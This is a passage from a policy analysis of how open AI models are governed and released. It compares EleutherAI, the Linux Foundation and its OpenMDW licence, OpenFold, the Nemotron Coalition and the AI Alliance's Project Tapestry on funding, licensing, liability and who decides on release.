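Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a server that anyone could join, with no formal membership. Anyone could propose a project, recruit volunteers and, once the plan was clear enough, ask for a share of the group's computing power. Nearly all discussion was public. *EleutherAI* reports that when the equipment for GPT-NeoX-20B was ready, the volunteers ran final checks and started training "without any dissenting responses". This was even looser than BigScience's consensus rule, and without a list of members it is hard to say whose silence counted as agreement.

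CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied the chips, had a clearer claim on the outcome. In January 2021 it agreed to provide them for free. In return, the volunteers would thank it prominently, make a compressed version of the model and publish the weights "for anyone to use". EleutherAI had planned to publish the weights anyway, but it made this promise to its main supplier a year before there was a finished model to test. If tests had later turned up something alarming, withholding the weights would have meant breaking the deal.

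CoreWeave's hosted service offered the model a week before EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022. EleutherAI had announced that date widely and felt bound by it, whether or not it was ready. The volunteers spent the week in "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis", which left little time to learn from how people used the hosted version. They tested the model on language, mathematics and general knowledge. Many design choices had aimed to make it better at programming, but the volunteers didn't test this because they had underestimated the cost.

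The test results were also fragile. Because of a software bug, the first announcement wrongly said that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than a smaller model on some tests. On one multiple-choice test, grading the full text of the answer instead of its letter raised scores by about as much as increasing model size from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. If a consortium's safety case depends on a score staying below some limit, the members should agree on the grading method before anyone sees the result.

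Working in public also made secrets hard to keep. Phang and colleagues write that they considered major releases seriously but could not scrutinize every conversation as closely. According to Leahy, EleutherAI never had a policy of publishing everything and held some discoveries back. In 2022 he co-founded the safety company Conjecture, where not publishing was the default. EleutherAI joked that he could legally force employees there not to share dangerous information.

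### What changed in 2023

EleutherAI nearly fell apart in 2022. Its volunteers were learning skills that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, and many left for OpenAI, Stability AI and new organisations. In early 2023 the group became a non-profit research institute led by Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. It announced that more than twenty regular contributors were working full time and that Leahy would sit on the board.

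The institute now had specific people who could make a decision and deal with its consequences. An EleutherAI member told Linåker and colleagues that the core team takes suggestions about its training and evaluation software but has the last word, because thousands of people use the evaluation tool. Volunteers still run their own projects on the server. For a shared base model, this division would make the staff responsible for release and the safety case and leave experiments to everyone else.

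The institute's funding also brought in new interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* lists the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI among the funders, alongside two philanthropic organisations. Both companies benefit from a supply of open models. This mix of funders makes it harder for any one of them to dictate a release, but it doesn't make the institute neutral about openness.

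### The Pile and the Common Pile

EleutherAI trained its early models on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection that volunteers assembled and published at the start of 2021. Other developers also used the Pile, which included Books3, a set of pirated copies of nearly 200,000 books. In October 2023 the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI over Books3, though they later dropped EleutherAI from the case. In July 2024 Proof News and Wired found that the Pile also contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos.

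A small non-profit can't pay the damages that a large company can, but it can still be sued alongside one. Incorporating had also given the authors a legal entity to sue. An informal group would have been harder to sue, but its individual volunteers might have been exposed to liability instead. Once other developers had copied the Pile, EleutherAI couldn't recall it, just as it couldn't recall the weights of a released model.

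EleutherAI responded by building a new dataset, the Common Pile, which it announced in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. That is encouraging, but those Llama models were already two years old or more, so the result doesn't show that licensed text is enough for a model near the frontier. Like late removal requests to BigCode, the new dataset did not affect models already trained on the old data.

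### EleutherAI's position in 2025–26

By November 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still favours open release and says it trains and publishes the models, data and tools that other researchers need to study AI. It calls AI potentially dangerous but opposes leaving decisions about the technology's future to the employees of a few companies.

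EleutherAI's safety work now bears more directly on its release decisions. In 2021 it mainly argued that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to publish. It now also develops safeguards meant to survive further training by people who have the weights. The Deep Ignorance experiments, for example, filtered dangerous material out of the training data. EleutherAI also runs a programme with the safety organisation FAR.AI on making open-weight models safer during pre-training.

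According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, EleutherAI does not want to join the race to build ever-larger models. It can therefore avoid releasing an open model at or near the frontier, which is the case its original arguments cover worst. A consortium whose members pay it to keep up with the leading models would face that case with every release.

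## The Linux Foundation: what a neutral host does and does not do

BigScience never became a legal entity, and EleutherAI took two and a half years to become one. The Linux Foundation offers projects a legal entity that already exists. It is an American non-profit that grew up around the Linux operating system and now hosts hundreds of projects, many of which bring together competing companies. That makes it the obvious precedent for a consortium with a shared base model. But nearly everything it hosts is software, which developers can fix after release.

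### What the foundation holds for a project

The foundation is a trade association, so it can serve its members' common business interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. When a company donates a project, the foundation usually takes over the trademarks and web addresses, signs contracts on the project's behalf and collects membership fees to pay for staff, lawyers and conferences. Contributors usually keep the copyright in their code rather than transferring it to the foundation, and they license it to everybody, so the donor and its rivals can all use the project.

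Owning the name gives the foundation some control over what others do with the code. Anyone can copy Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines, but a company may call its version "Certified Kubernetes" only if that version passes public tests. A consortium could require similar tests before a derivative could use its model's name, even if the licence let people do whatever they liked with the weights.

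In large projects at the foundation, a governing board usually controls the budget, while a technical committee or the maintainers (the programmers who approve changes) control the code. Companies pay for seats on the board. The split is meant to stop them from buying influence over the code with their membership fees, but they can still hire the maintainers.

### PyTorch's move from Meta

PyTorch is software for building and training neural networks, and most AI researchers use it. Meta developed it and moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation, inside the Linux Foundation, in September 2022. The first board had representatives from Meta, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022).

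PyTorch's name and business decisions moved to the foundation, where Meta held one of six board seats. Technical decisions stayed with individual maintainers (PyTorch, 2022), many of whom worked at Meta. Meta also kept the copyright in the code its staff had written. The company promised "a clear separation between the business and technical governance of PyTorch" (quoted in Virtualization Review, 2022).

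This separation suits PyTorch because publishing a new version is a routine technical matter, and the maintainers can fix a mistake a few days later. Publishing a base model's weights is permanent and may expose the members to lawsuits, so it is both a technical and a business decision. If the board decides, the organisations that paid for seats can release a model over the objections of the engineers who tested it. Leaving the decision to the maintainers would let a few engineers, perhaps with the same employer, take a risk on behalf of all nine members of the example consortium. A consortium that copied PyTorch's rules would need an extra rule for this decision, which it might give to a separate body like the staged release board that researchers proposed after GPT-2.

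### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation used a similar arrangement in December 2025 for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each contributed a project to the new Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Block contributed goose, an agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents.

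The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, a pot of money inside the Linux Foundation with its own board. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) legally became a "series", or compartment, of LF Projects, LLC, a company that holds projects for the Linux Foundation. That company's policies, including its trademark guidelines, now apply to MCP.

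Anthropic gave up the name and sole control of the money, but its employees can still hold the top technical posts. One of them, Den Delimarsky, became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's contributor rules let Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers below them. Only Lead Maintainers may propose a change to the protocol's governance rules, which then needs the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, LLC. Lead Maintainers can therefore choose who votes on their proposals, and the host's approval is the only check outside their control.

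Rivals seem willing to work under these rules. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly launched an MCP extension that lets tools show charts and forms inside a conversation. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) credits this to MCP's move to a neutral host. David Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board, so he has an interest in that explanation, but OpenAI would plausibly rather build on a standard whose name Anthropic doesn't own.

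The Agentic AI Foundation charges its Platinum members $350,000, and each gets a guaranteed seat on the board. All eight Platinum memberships are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a shared representative. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on how many people they employ, and must also join the Linux Foundation. Universities, governments and non-profits can join for free but get no vote. The board also appointed a Technical Committee, which reviews new projects and has one representative from each Platinum member. So the companies that pay the most have seats on both bodies, although the committee does not run MCP.

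This scheme would not pay for a base model. The eight Platinum members together pay $2.8 million at list price, and the 18 new Gold members that Nalley names would add $3.6 million. The total is about a quarter of the $25 million that the example consortium needs for chip rental alone. The consortium would need much larger contributions, probably from a few companies with computing power to spare. Limiting each company to one seat would not stop those companies from threatening to leave.

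### OpenMDW, a licence without use restrictions

A model release can include code, weights, data and documents, and publishers often leave some of these out. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes by completeness. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds training and testing code, and the highest adds the training data. The framework does not grade safety, so a dangerous model could reach the highest class. Still, outsiders can check more of a safety case when they have the data, such as a claim that the developers removed material on pathogens.

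Under the framework, publishers had to choose a suitable licence for each kind of material. For documents, for example, LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch, recommends Creative Commons licences. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) says university researchers found choosing these licences complicated, and asks the Open Source Initiative to approve a single licence for everything in a release. The foundation developed this licence, called OpenMDW (for "open model, data and weights"), with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, according to Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*. The first version came out in 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026.

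OpenMDW-1.1 is a licence of less than a page. It lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" for free, under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that apply. People who pass the material on must include the licence and any existing notices of copyright and origin. The licence places no conditions on the model's output. It offers no warranty and excludes the providers' liability. Users are "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material, so if the training data contained pirated books, the licence gives users no claim against the model's publisher.

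The OpenMDW license doesn't restrict use. As long as it obeyed the law, an insurer could let an OpenMDW model reject claims with no human involved, which BLOOM's terms would probably forbid.

For a shared safety case, it matters more that OpenMDW doesn't require derivatives to include documentation. It has no equivalent of BigCode's model card rule, and Dolan points out that it also drops the Apache licence's requirement to mark changed files. A company could fine-tune the example consortium's model and publish the result without mentioning the change or the assumptions of use. The licence's list of rights does not include trademarks, so the consortium could perhaps use its trademark to reserve the model's name for derivatives with proper documentation, but a company could avoid that condition by using another name.

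The one clause that can end a user's rights caused an argument at the Open Source Initiative. Under version 1.1, anyone who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright loses their licence to it, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 had covered only patents. The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected that a programmer whose code a model publisher had deliberately copied would have to give up the model to sue. Dolan replied that the programmer could still sue for every remedy, and would hardly want to keep using a model they were calling unlawful in court, especially with so many others available. That reply works less well for a consortium, because a member that had paid for the model and built its products on it could not easily switch to another.

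The clause also shows how a supplier can influence a neutral host without a vote. Nvidia's own model licence inspired it, according to a message from Dolan quoted in the *For Approval* discussion. On the day version 1.1 came out, Nvidia announced that it would adopt OpenMDW. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's website, counts 48 groups of models released under it, 30 of them Nvidia's. The licence's largest user got a term it already liked, though this isn't evidence of favouritism, because the clause protects every publisher equally.

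All of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 models use the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model for agents released on 11 August (NVIDIA, 2026). The Linux Foundation maintains the text of the licence and has no say over the models. Nvidia decides what to train, how to test it, when to publish it and which models get the new terms. It did not relicense the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026).

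A foundation that held the rights to a model could promise that later versions would keep the same licence. Nicolas Flores-Herr, who leads a team building language models at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, calls for non-profits of this kind because companies can move to stricter terms whenever they like (foreword to Osborne, 2025, *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI*).

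### Why weights are harder to look after than code

In the same report, Michael Yuan, the founder of the open-source group GOSIM, says that publishing only a model's weights is equivalent to publishing compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that programmers produce from source code. The comparison is right about readability, because nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights. But programmers can rebuild a binary from its source in minutes or hours, and they rarely modify one directly. Rebuilding a model from its data takes another training run, whereas people routinely modify weights directly by fine-tuning them.

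If somebody finds a security hole in Linux, a programmer can change a few lines, other maintainers can read the change, and everyone who uses Linux can install it. If somebody finds the example consortium's model giving dangerous chemistry advice, the steward can train it further to refuse, but this may change any of its 200 billion weights, and no reviewer can read the difference between the two versions. The steward has to test the new version for the fault and for anything else the training may have disturbed. Companies that have already built derivatives then have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new base and test again, or try to correct each derivative separately.

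Code review can fail too. In March 2024 an engineer noticed that remote logins on a test machine were unusually slow, and discovered that a trusted maintainer had planted a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Part of the back door was in binary test files, which reviewers had no practical way to read. The most important file in a model release, the one containing the weights, is also binary and just as impractical to review by reading.

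Forking, which means copying a project to develop it in another direction, matters for governance because it lets unhappy participants leave and continue the work on their own. In late 2014, developers who disliked how the company Joyent ran Node.js, a popular tool for web servers, started their own version. The two sides reunited in 2015 under a new foundation at the Linux Foundation. Joyent had a reason to compromise because the developers could take all the code with them.

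The cost of forking a base model depends on what the fork needs to change. If a member of the example consortium can get the behaviour it wants by training on a billion more tokens, chip rental costs about $1,700 by the same rule of thumb as before. If it thinks the steward chose the wrong pre-training data, starting again costs $25 million. Members can therefore leave with the current model, but most can't afford to make the next one, so they have less power over the steward than Node.js developers had over Joyent. Forks of a model are also hard to reunite. Programmers can usually merge two sets of code changes and see where they conflict, but people who merge two fine-tuned models, for example by averaging their weights, have to test the result to find out how it behaves.

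Communities also form differently around models than around open-source software. Linåker and colleagues summarise earlier research in which 1% of the models on Hugging Face received 99% of the downloads, and even popular models mostly had users instead of co-developers. These users asked for documentation, help or wider access, but seldom improved the model. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, similarly observed in July 2026 that communities built open-source software together, whereas companies generally finish a model before they share it.

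A consortium should probably not count on volunteers to maintain its model, then, but it could get help with the work around it. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and concluded that collaboration in open model projects covers data, software, evaluation, computing and community work as well as the model itself. A test suite is ordinary code that outsiders can read and fix, so a consortium could run one much as the Linux Foundation runs its projects and leave pre-training to a small team. Marin, a newer project, is trying to go further by using public proposals and code review to develop the model itself. Its reviewers can catch a bad decision before a training run, but they still can't read the resulting weights.

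The foundation's AI projects fit this pattern. Besides PyTorch, the PyTorch Foundation hosts vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray and Helion, which are all software, and Safetensors, a file format for storing weights. The Linux Foundation has also hosted the Open Model Initiative, a project to make models. But its long record is with shared software, which is little evidence of whether it could oversee the release of a powerful model.

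### Where the host's neutrality ends

A host can be neutral between vendors and still take a side on whether to publish weights. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance and signed an open letter, with companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, that asked governments to encourage open frontier models. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. That may be right, but a consortium member who wanted to delay a release could reasonably doubt that the foundation was the best host to run the vote on it.

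The law of the host's home country is a harder limit. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer employed by the foundation, removed about a dozen people from the list of maintainers of the kernel, the core of Linux. Most of them had Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements". A few days later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed that the reason was sanctions against Russia and refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, then summarized the legal advice, which was that nobody could be on the list if their employer was under US sanctions or owned by a company that was.

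No technical committee had found fault with these people's work, and the other maintainers had no vote on the matter. The developers could still download, use and modify Linux, because its licence gives everyone that right. A consortium member in the same position would lose more. If the US government sanctioned one of the nine organisations before the weights were public, an American host would have to cut it off from a model it had helped pay for, even if the other eight objected.

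American restrictions don't always exclude a foreign company. Huawei has been under US export controls since 2019, yet it is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation. Export controls differ from sanctions and mostly do not cover material that is already public. A consortium with members in several countries could not count on that exemption during the early steps of a staged release, when the weights are not yet public. According to OpenUK, the US government has already used its powers to deny some American AI models to people who are not US citizens.

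A host can move to another country. RISC-V International, which maintains an open chip design and has many Chinese members, moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade policy. But American companies and engineers must obey American law wherever the host is, and so must cloud providers that rent out chips in the United States.

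## Companies that pooled resources for one model: OpenFold, the Open Model Initiative and the Nemotron Coalition

A host such as the Linux Foundation supplies a legal entity, but somebody still has to pay for training and decide what to train. Drug companies have done this since 2022 through OpenFold, a non-profit consortium that makes models of protein structure. Three image-generation companies announced a similar plan, the Open Model Initiative, in 2024. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies but kept most of the control.

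### OpenFold's members and its model

Proteins are chains of amino acids folded into complicated shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 predicts these shapes, including how a protein looks with a drug molecule attached. Drug companies would like to use it, but only individuals, non-commercial organisations and journalists may, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. OpenFold3 is an open reproduction that companies can use too.

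The OpenFold Consortium says it was founded in February 2022 by Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, Cyrus Biotechnology, Arzeda, Outpace Bio and Genentech's Prescient Design. Bayer joined later, and in June 2026 the consortium announced eleven more members, including the Japanese drug company Daiichi Sankyo. The consortium's legal home is the Open Molecular Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts scientific software. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, works for a drug company, and employees of Novo Nordisk and Bayer are executive members.

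Congruence Therapeutics said it had joined OpenFold for "early access to data sets" and a chance to steer research, according to SandboxAQ's *OpenFold AI Research Consortium Welcomes Six New Members*. Lambert expects companies to pay for similar benefits in a language-model consortium. OpenFold also funds fellowships in David Baker's laboratory for new antibody models, on condition that the code is released under permissive licences.

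The OpenFold Consortium credits OpenFold3 to a team led by AlQuraishi's laboratory, the Bioresilience Program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and the Steinegger Lab at Seoul National University. Members and partners contributed money, computing and expertise, but the members did not try to train the model by committee. This is some evidence against Lambert's worry that a consortium cannot give its training team a clear direction, although this team had an unusually clear target because it was reproducing an existing model.

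The OpenFold Consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, trained on more than 300,000 experimentally determined structures and over 13 million synthetic ones. The software's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification and does not forbid particular uses. In March 2026 the consortium published the training data, along with updated weights, code and evaluation scripts. It reported that OpenFold3 was competitive with AlphaFold3 on most tasks but still had trouble predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

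Outsiders can therefore repeat the training and check the published scores. They can also adapt the model with modest computing power. In *TurboPairFormer* (2026), researchers testing faster training software fine-tuned OpenFold3 without needing OpenFold's permission. They used 16 chips and 9,297 structures of kinases, a family of proteins.

Unlike BigScience, OpenFold has kept working on its model. SBGrid Consortium's *Software Updates* (2026) lists a new version on 29 October 2026, a year after the preview. But OpenFold needs continued funding for computing, data and engineers, as it said when it published the training data.

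Drug companies have an unusually good reason to share this model. They compete to sell drugs, and most don't sell structure predictions, so they lose little business when a rival uses the same public model. Lucas Nivon, the head of Cyrus Biotechnology, hopes OpenFold will become a standard "similar to how Linux has functioned for tech". A consortium of companies that sell language models would have a harder time, because the shared model could compete with its members' products.

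### How drug companies train OpenFold3 on private data

The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have many more in their own files. The software company Apheris runs a network of nine drug companies, separate from OpenFold. Five members (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) fine-tuned OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 private structures without showing one another the structures.

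They used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model where its data already is. Each company ran 16 chips inside its own secure systems. After ten training steps, each company sent out an update to the weights of roughly 2 gigabytes. A central program combined the five updates, and the companies began the next round from the combined model.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each training round had to wait for the slowest company. A 24-second delay in each of 100 rounds would set all five companies back 40 minutes. Apheris therefore let a company into a training cycle only after it had finished its security approvals and set up its computers. A company that wasn't ready had to wait for the next cycle.

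The five companies used 80 chips for almost a month. At the example consortium's price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost at most about $115,000, or less than half a percent of the consortium's chip rental for its base model. Apheris reports that the resulting model beat the best public model by 10 to 11 percentage points on two measures of accuracy. It also beat every version fine-tuned on a single company's data, which suggests that pooling helped. But Apheris sells the technology, and the advantage may be smaller on other data because the 1,056 test structures came from the same five companies.

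The participating companies own the new weights. A Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reported no plans to offer the model to anyone outside the network. The Apache licence allows the companies to withhold it. However, Apheris shared its fix for a memory leak in the training software with the public.

OpenBind, a British initiative, shares more. It planned to fine-tune OpenFold3 on data from its collaborators' experiments, and Diamond Light Source announced in *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* that researchers worldwide would get the initiative's first dataset and model for free.

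A language-model consortium should expect some members to keep their best derivatives private. The steward then could not test the versions that matter most to those members' customers and would depend on the members to report faults in the shared base.

### Whether biological risk affected OpenFold's release

A model that helps a company design medicines might also help someone design a toxin. OpenFold's announcements of October 2025 and March 2026 do not mention biological misuse. The OpenFold Consortium describes its mission as bringing "AI systems with the ability to engineer the molecules of life" to everyone, without a caveat about dangerous uses. Its developers may have discussed the subject privately, especially since one of the leading groups works on bioresilience, but nothing in these documents suggests that biological risk delayed the release or changed what OpenFold published.

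Other developers have considered misuse before releasing their models. Google DeepMind explained its reasoning in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). *AI and biosecurity* (2024) reports that a group of biological-model developers also promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and argues that such voluntary promises are necessary but not enough.

AlphaFold3's restrictions are a poor model for biosecurity, however. They exclude Novo Nordisk and admit individuals, whereas a biosecurity rule would depend on who the user is and what they intend to do. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk, verifying that users are legitimate and overseeing what they do through controlled access. OpenFold can no longer adopt this approach for OpenFold3, but it could for a later model.

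Publishing OpenFold3 may still have been reasonable. The model predicts the structure of a molecule that someone has already specified. Its output does not include instructions for making the molecule, although designers can use it to check candidates from other programs. Apheris lists several other models with results comparable to AlphaFold3's on a standard test, so withholding OpenFold3 might have done little to hinder someone with the skill to misuse it. OpenFold could have made this argument in a short safety case, and outside specialists could have challenged it before release.

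The drug companies' private network does test for leaks. Apheris says it attacks the trained models to check that they don't reveal members' confidential structures. Consortium members will probably pay for this kind of test without being asked, because a leak would hurt them. Misuse would mostly hurt people outside the consortium, so the charter needs to require tests for it.

Distributors may not do the testing either. Nvidia offers a packaged version of OpenFold3 but states that it neither owns nor developed the model, and it makes users responsible for obeying the law (NVIDIA, 2026).

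### The Open Model Initiative's plan for an image model

The Open Model Initiative was a response to recent licensing decisions by suppliers of image models. Its founders were Invoke, which sells image-generation software to professional studios, the model-sharing site Civitai, and Comfy Org, the company behind the image-generation tool ComfyUI. The Linux Foundation adopted the project in August 2024, according to FOSS Force's *Linux Foundation Announces ‘Open Model Initiative’ to Promote Openly Licensed AI Models*, and said the licensing decisions had made it harder for businesses to adopt image models.

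The Open Model Initiative planned to release models under irrevocable licences, with no recurring fees and no deletion clauses. A deletion clause lets the licensor order users to delete the model, so a studio could lose a tool its work depends on. The founders also wanted a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. FOSS Force noted that no such licence for models existed yet, and the Linux Foundation did not publish its OpenMDW model licence until the following year.

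The founders had not yet settled who would make decisions. They planned to start by creating a governance framework and working groups, surveying the open-source community about what it wanted, and setting standards to make tools work together. But they had already decided that the model should be openly licensed, good enough to compete, and "ethical".

They used "ethical" to mean addressing "major, substantiated complaints about unconsented references to artists and other individuals", while recognising fair use. This is narrower than promising to train only on pictures whose makers have agreed. The developers could delete an artist's name from the captions but keep the pictures, so the model would still learn the style but not connect it with the name. Or they could remove the pictures too, so the model would learn less and might be less useful to illustrators.

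Someone would also have to decide which complaints were substantiated. The three founders would have a conflict of interest, because they would need a capable model and upholding a complaint could make it less capable. An outside panel would have less of one, but it would have to finish its review before training began.

One large advantage of excluding material from the base model over restricting its use is that every derivative starts without the material. But exclusion also limits users with a good reason to want it, such as a studio working with the artist's consent. That studio could fine-tune the model on the artist's work, and so could anyone else with copies of the pictures.

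### What Nvidia promised the Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 with eight members. Mistral AI, a French model developer, has the largest role. It is developing the first base model jointly with Nvidia on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service. Nvidia promised to share the model openly and base its Nemotron 4 models on it.

The other members bring more specialised skills. Black Forest Labs makes image and video models, Cursor has tests based on real programming work, LangChain makes software for building agents, and Sarvam AI works on Indian language technology. The remaining members are Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia expects members to help with post-training and later development, but Mistral is the only one with a stated role in pre-training the base model.

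The launch announcement does not set out a charter. It mentions no board, votes or membership fee, and no right for a departing member to take a copy of the unfinished model. It also doesn't promise members access before the public. The main benefit it describes, an open model to build on, would be available to everyone.

The announcement ends with a disclaimer that leaves the development, release and timing of product features to "the sole discretion of NVIDIA" and denies liability for delay or failure to deliver. Large companies routinely issue general public disclaimers like this, which would not normally cancel a separate contract with Mistral or another member. But a member without such a contract would have little to enforce.

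On the published terms, the coalition is not vendor-neutral. Nvidia can decide alone, so the word "coalition" describes only who contributes. Nvidia also owns the Nemotron name, whereas Meta gave up PyTorch's name when it moved that project to a foundation.

BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) cites an August 2026 report by The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion parameters and that employees thought it could be ready as early as late fall. Nvidia had not set a date. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. It credited the coalition with contributing "data, expertise and domain intelligence" and said that cybersecurity companies had joined.

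Nvidia says it is investing because every company and country needs open frontier models it can rely on. It also has a commercial reason, since it sells chips that meet the demand for compute. Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that Nvidia's approach to agents underlines that they "will drive durable compute demand". Both motives give Nvidia more reason to publish capable models often than to hold one back for several months of testing.

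The contributions listed at the launch don't fill that gap. Cursor's tests measure how well a model programs, and LangChain plans to evaluate how it performs in agents. Of the eight members' chief executives quoted in the announcement, only Misha Laskin of Reflection mentions safe models. The new cybersecurity partners might help Nvidia look for misuse, but helping to build a model is different from deciding whether it is safe to publish. Nvidia also announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for companies to assess model risk, on the same day as Nemotron 4 Super.

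### What members gain and lose under one lead company

The differences are easiest to see side by side. The entries for the Open Model Initiative describe its 2024 plan.

| | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 | Members and partners give money, computing and expertise | Anyone | The consortium, whose release announcements name no approving body | The developers publish accuracy tests that anyone can repeat |
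| Open Model Initiative | The published agenda gives no budget | Anyone, under an irrevocable licence | A governance framework that the founders had still to write | The published agenda names no tester |
| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia supplies the cloud; members contribute data, tests and staff expertise | Anyone after release; the launch announcement does not settle who holds copies before it | Nvidia | Nvidia, with tests contributed by members |

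A lead company like Nvidia can start training quickly because it already has the chips, engineers and money, and does not need nine organisations to approve a budget. OpenFold had to raise money from its members. The two projects' schedules are weak evidence of which arrangement is faster, because Nemotron 4 Super is a very different kind of model and both took time. OpenFold's preview came out about six months after the April date that Nature had expected, and Nemotron 4 Super will not arrive until at least nine months after the coalition's launch.

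The advantage of having a lead company is clearer when it comes to responsibility. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a Nemotron model knows which company released it, and that company has the staff to train a corrected version, whereas anyone who found one in BLOOM had only a mailing list to contact. A lead company that keeps all the unreleased weights on its own servers can also stage a release without worrying that a member will publish them early. But no coalition member has a published right to stop Nvidia from releasing a model that does badly in tests.

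Members would suffer most if Nvidia released one model openly and then restricted the next. For example, it could publish Nemotron 4 under OpenMDW, as it did with Nemotron 3.5, but keep Nemotron 5 for paying customers. Members could use Nemotron 4 indefinitely, but it would gradually fall behind. They could not take back the expertise they had put into it, and any data they had contributed would already have shaped the weights.

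Mistral and Reflection train models of their own, so they could carry on. A member that mainly builds tools on other people's models would need another supplier. OpenFold's members are safer in this respect, since another team could retrain OpenFold3 from the public data and code. In its launch announcement, Nvidia promises an open model but does not promise to publish what another team would need to rebuild it.

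A contract could reduce this risk. Nvidia might agree to give a year's notice before changing its licence, or to deposit the weights and training records with an independent host that would pass them to the members if Nvidia abandoned the project. The members would have to define "abandoned" carefully. If a six-month delay to a release counted, the host would have to hand over the weights even when Nvidia had delayed because its testers had found something dangerous.

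## Project Tapestry: the AI Alliance's attempt at a jointly trained base model

Members of the Nemotron Coalition would need a contract to protect them if Nvidia changed its plans. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants to build that protection into the training process. In its Project Tapestry, partners in several countries would train one base model together, keep their own data local and own any derivatives they made. They have completed two proofs of concept and planned to train a small first base model by the end of 2026.

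### From an IBM and Meta initiative to two non-profits

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI development. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits. One, a 501(c)(3) under US tax law, runs research, education and open-source projects. The other, a 501(c)(6) trade association, campaigns for open-source AI and works on standards. Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta were the founding co-chairs of both boards.

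Meta no longer appears on either board. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page lists six people for the 501(c)(3) body:

- Annunziata, now the only chairman
- Christopher Nguyen, head of the industrial AI company Aitomatic
- Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs
- Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks
- Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, which archives web pages
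- Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery

For the trade association, the page lists only Annunziata.

IBM therefore has one of the six seats on the board of the body that hosts Tapestry and cannot outvote the others. But the same few people fill several roles. Nguyen is both Tapestry's chief architect and a board member, and his company belongs to the consortium. Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, works for both IBM and the Alliance. This overlap is normal for a young project, but it leaves few insiders who could review a release without judging their own work.

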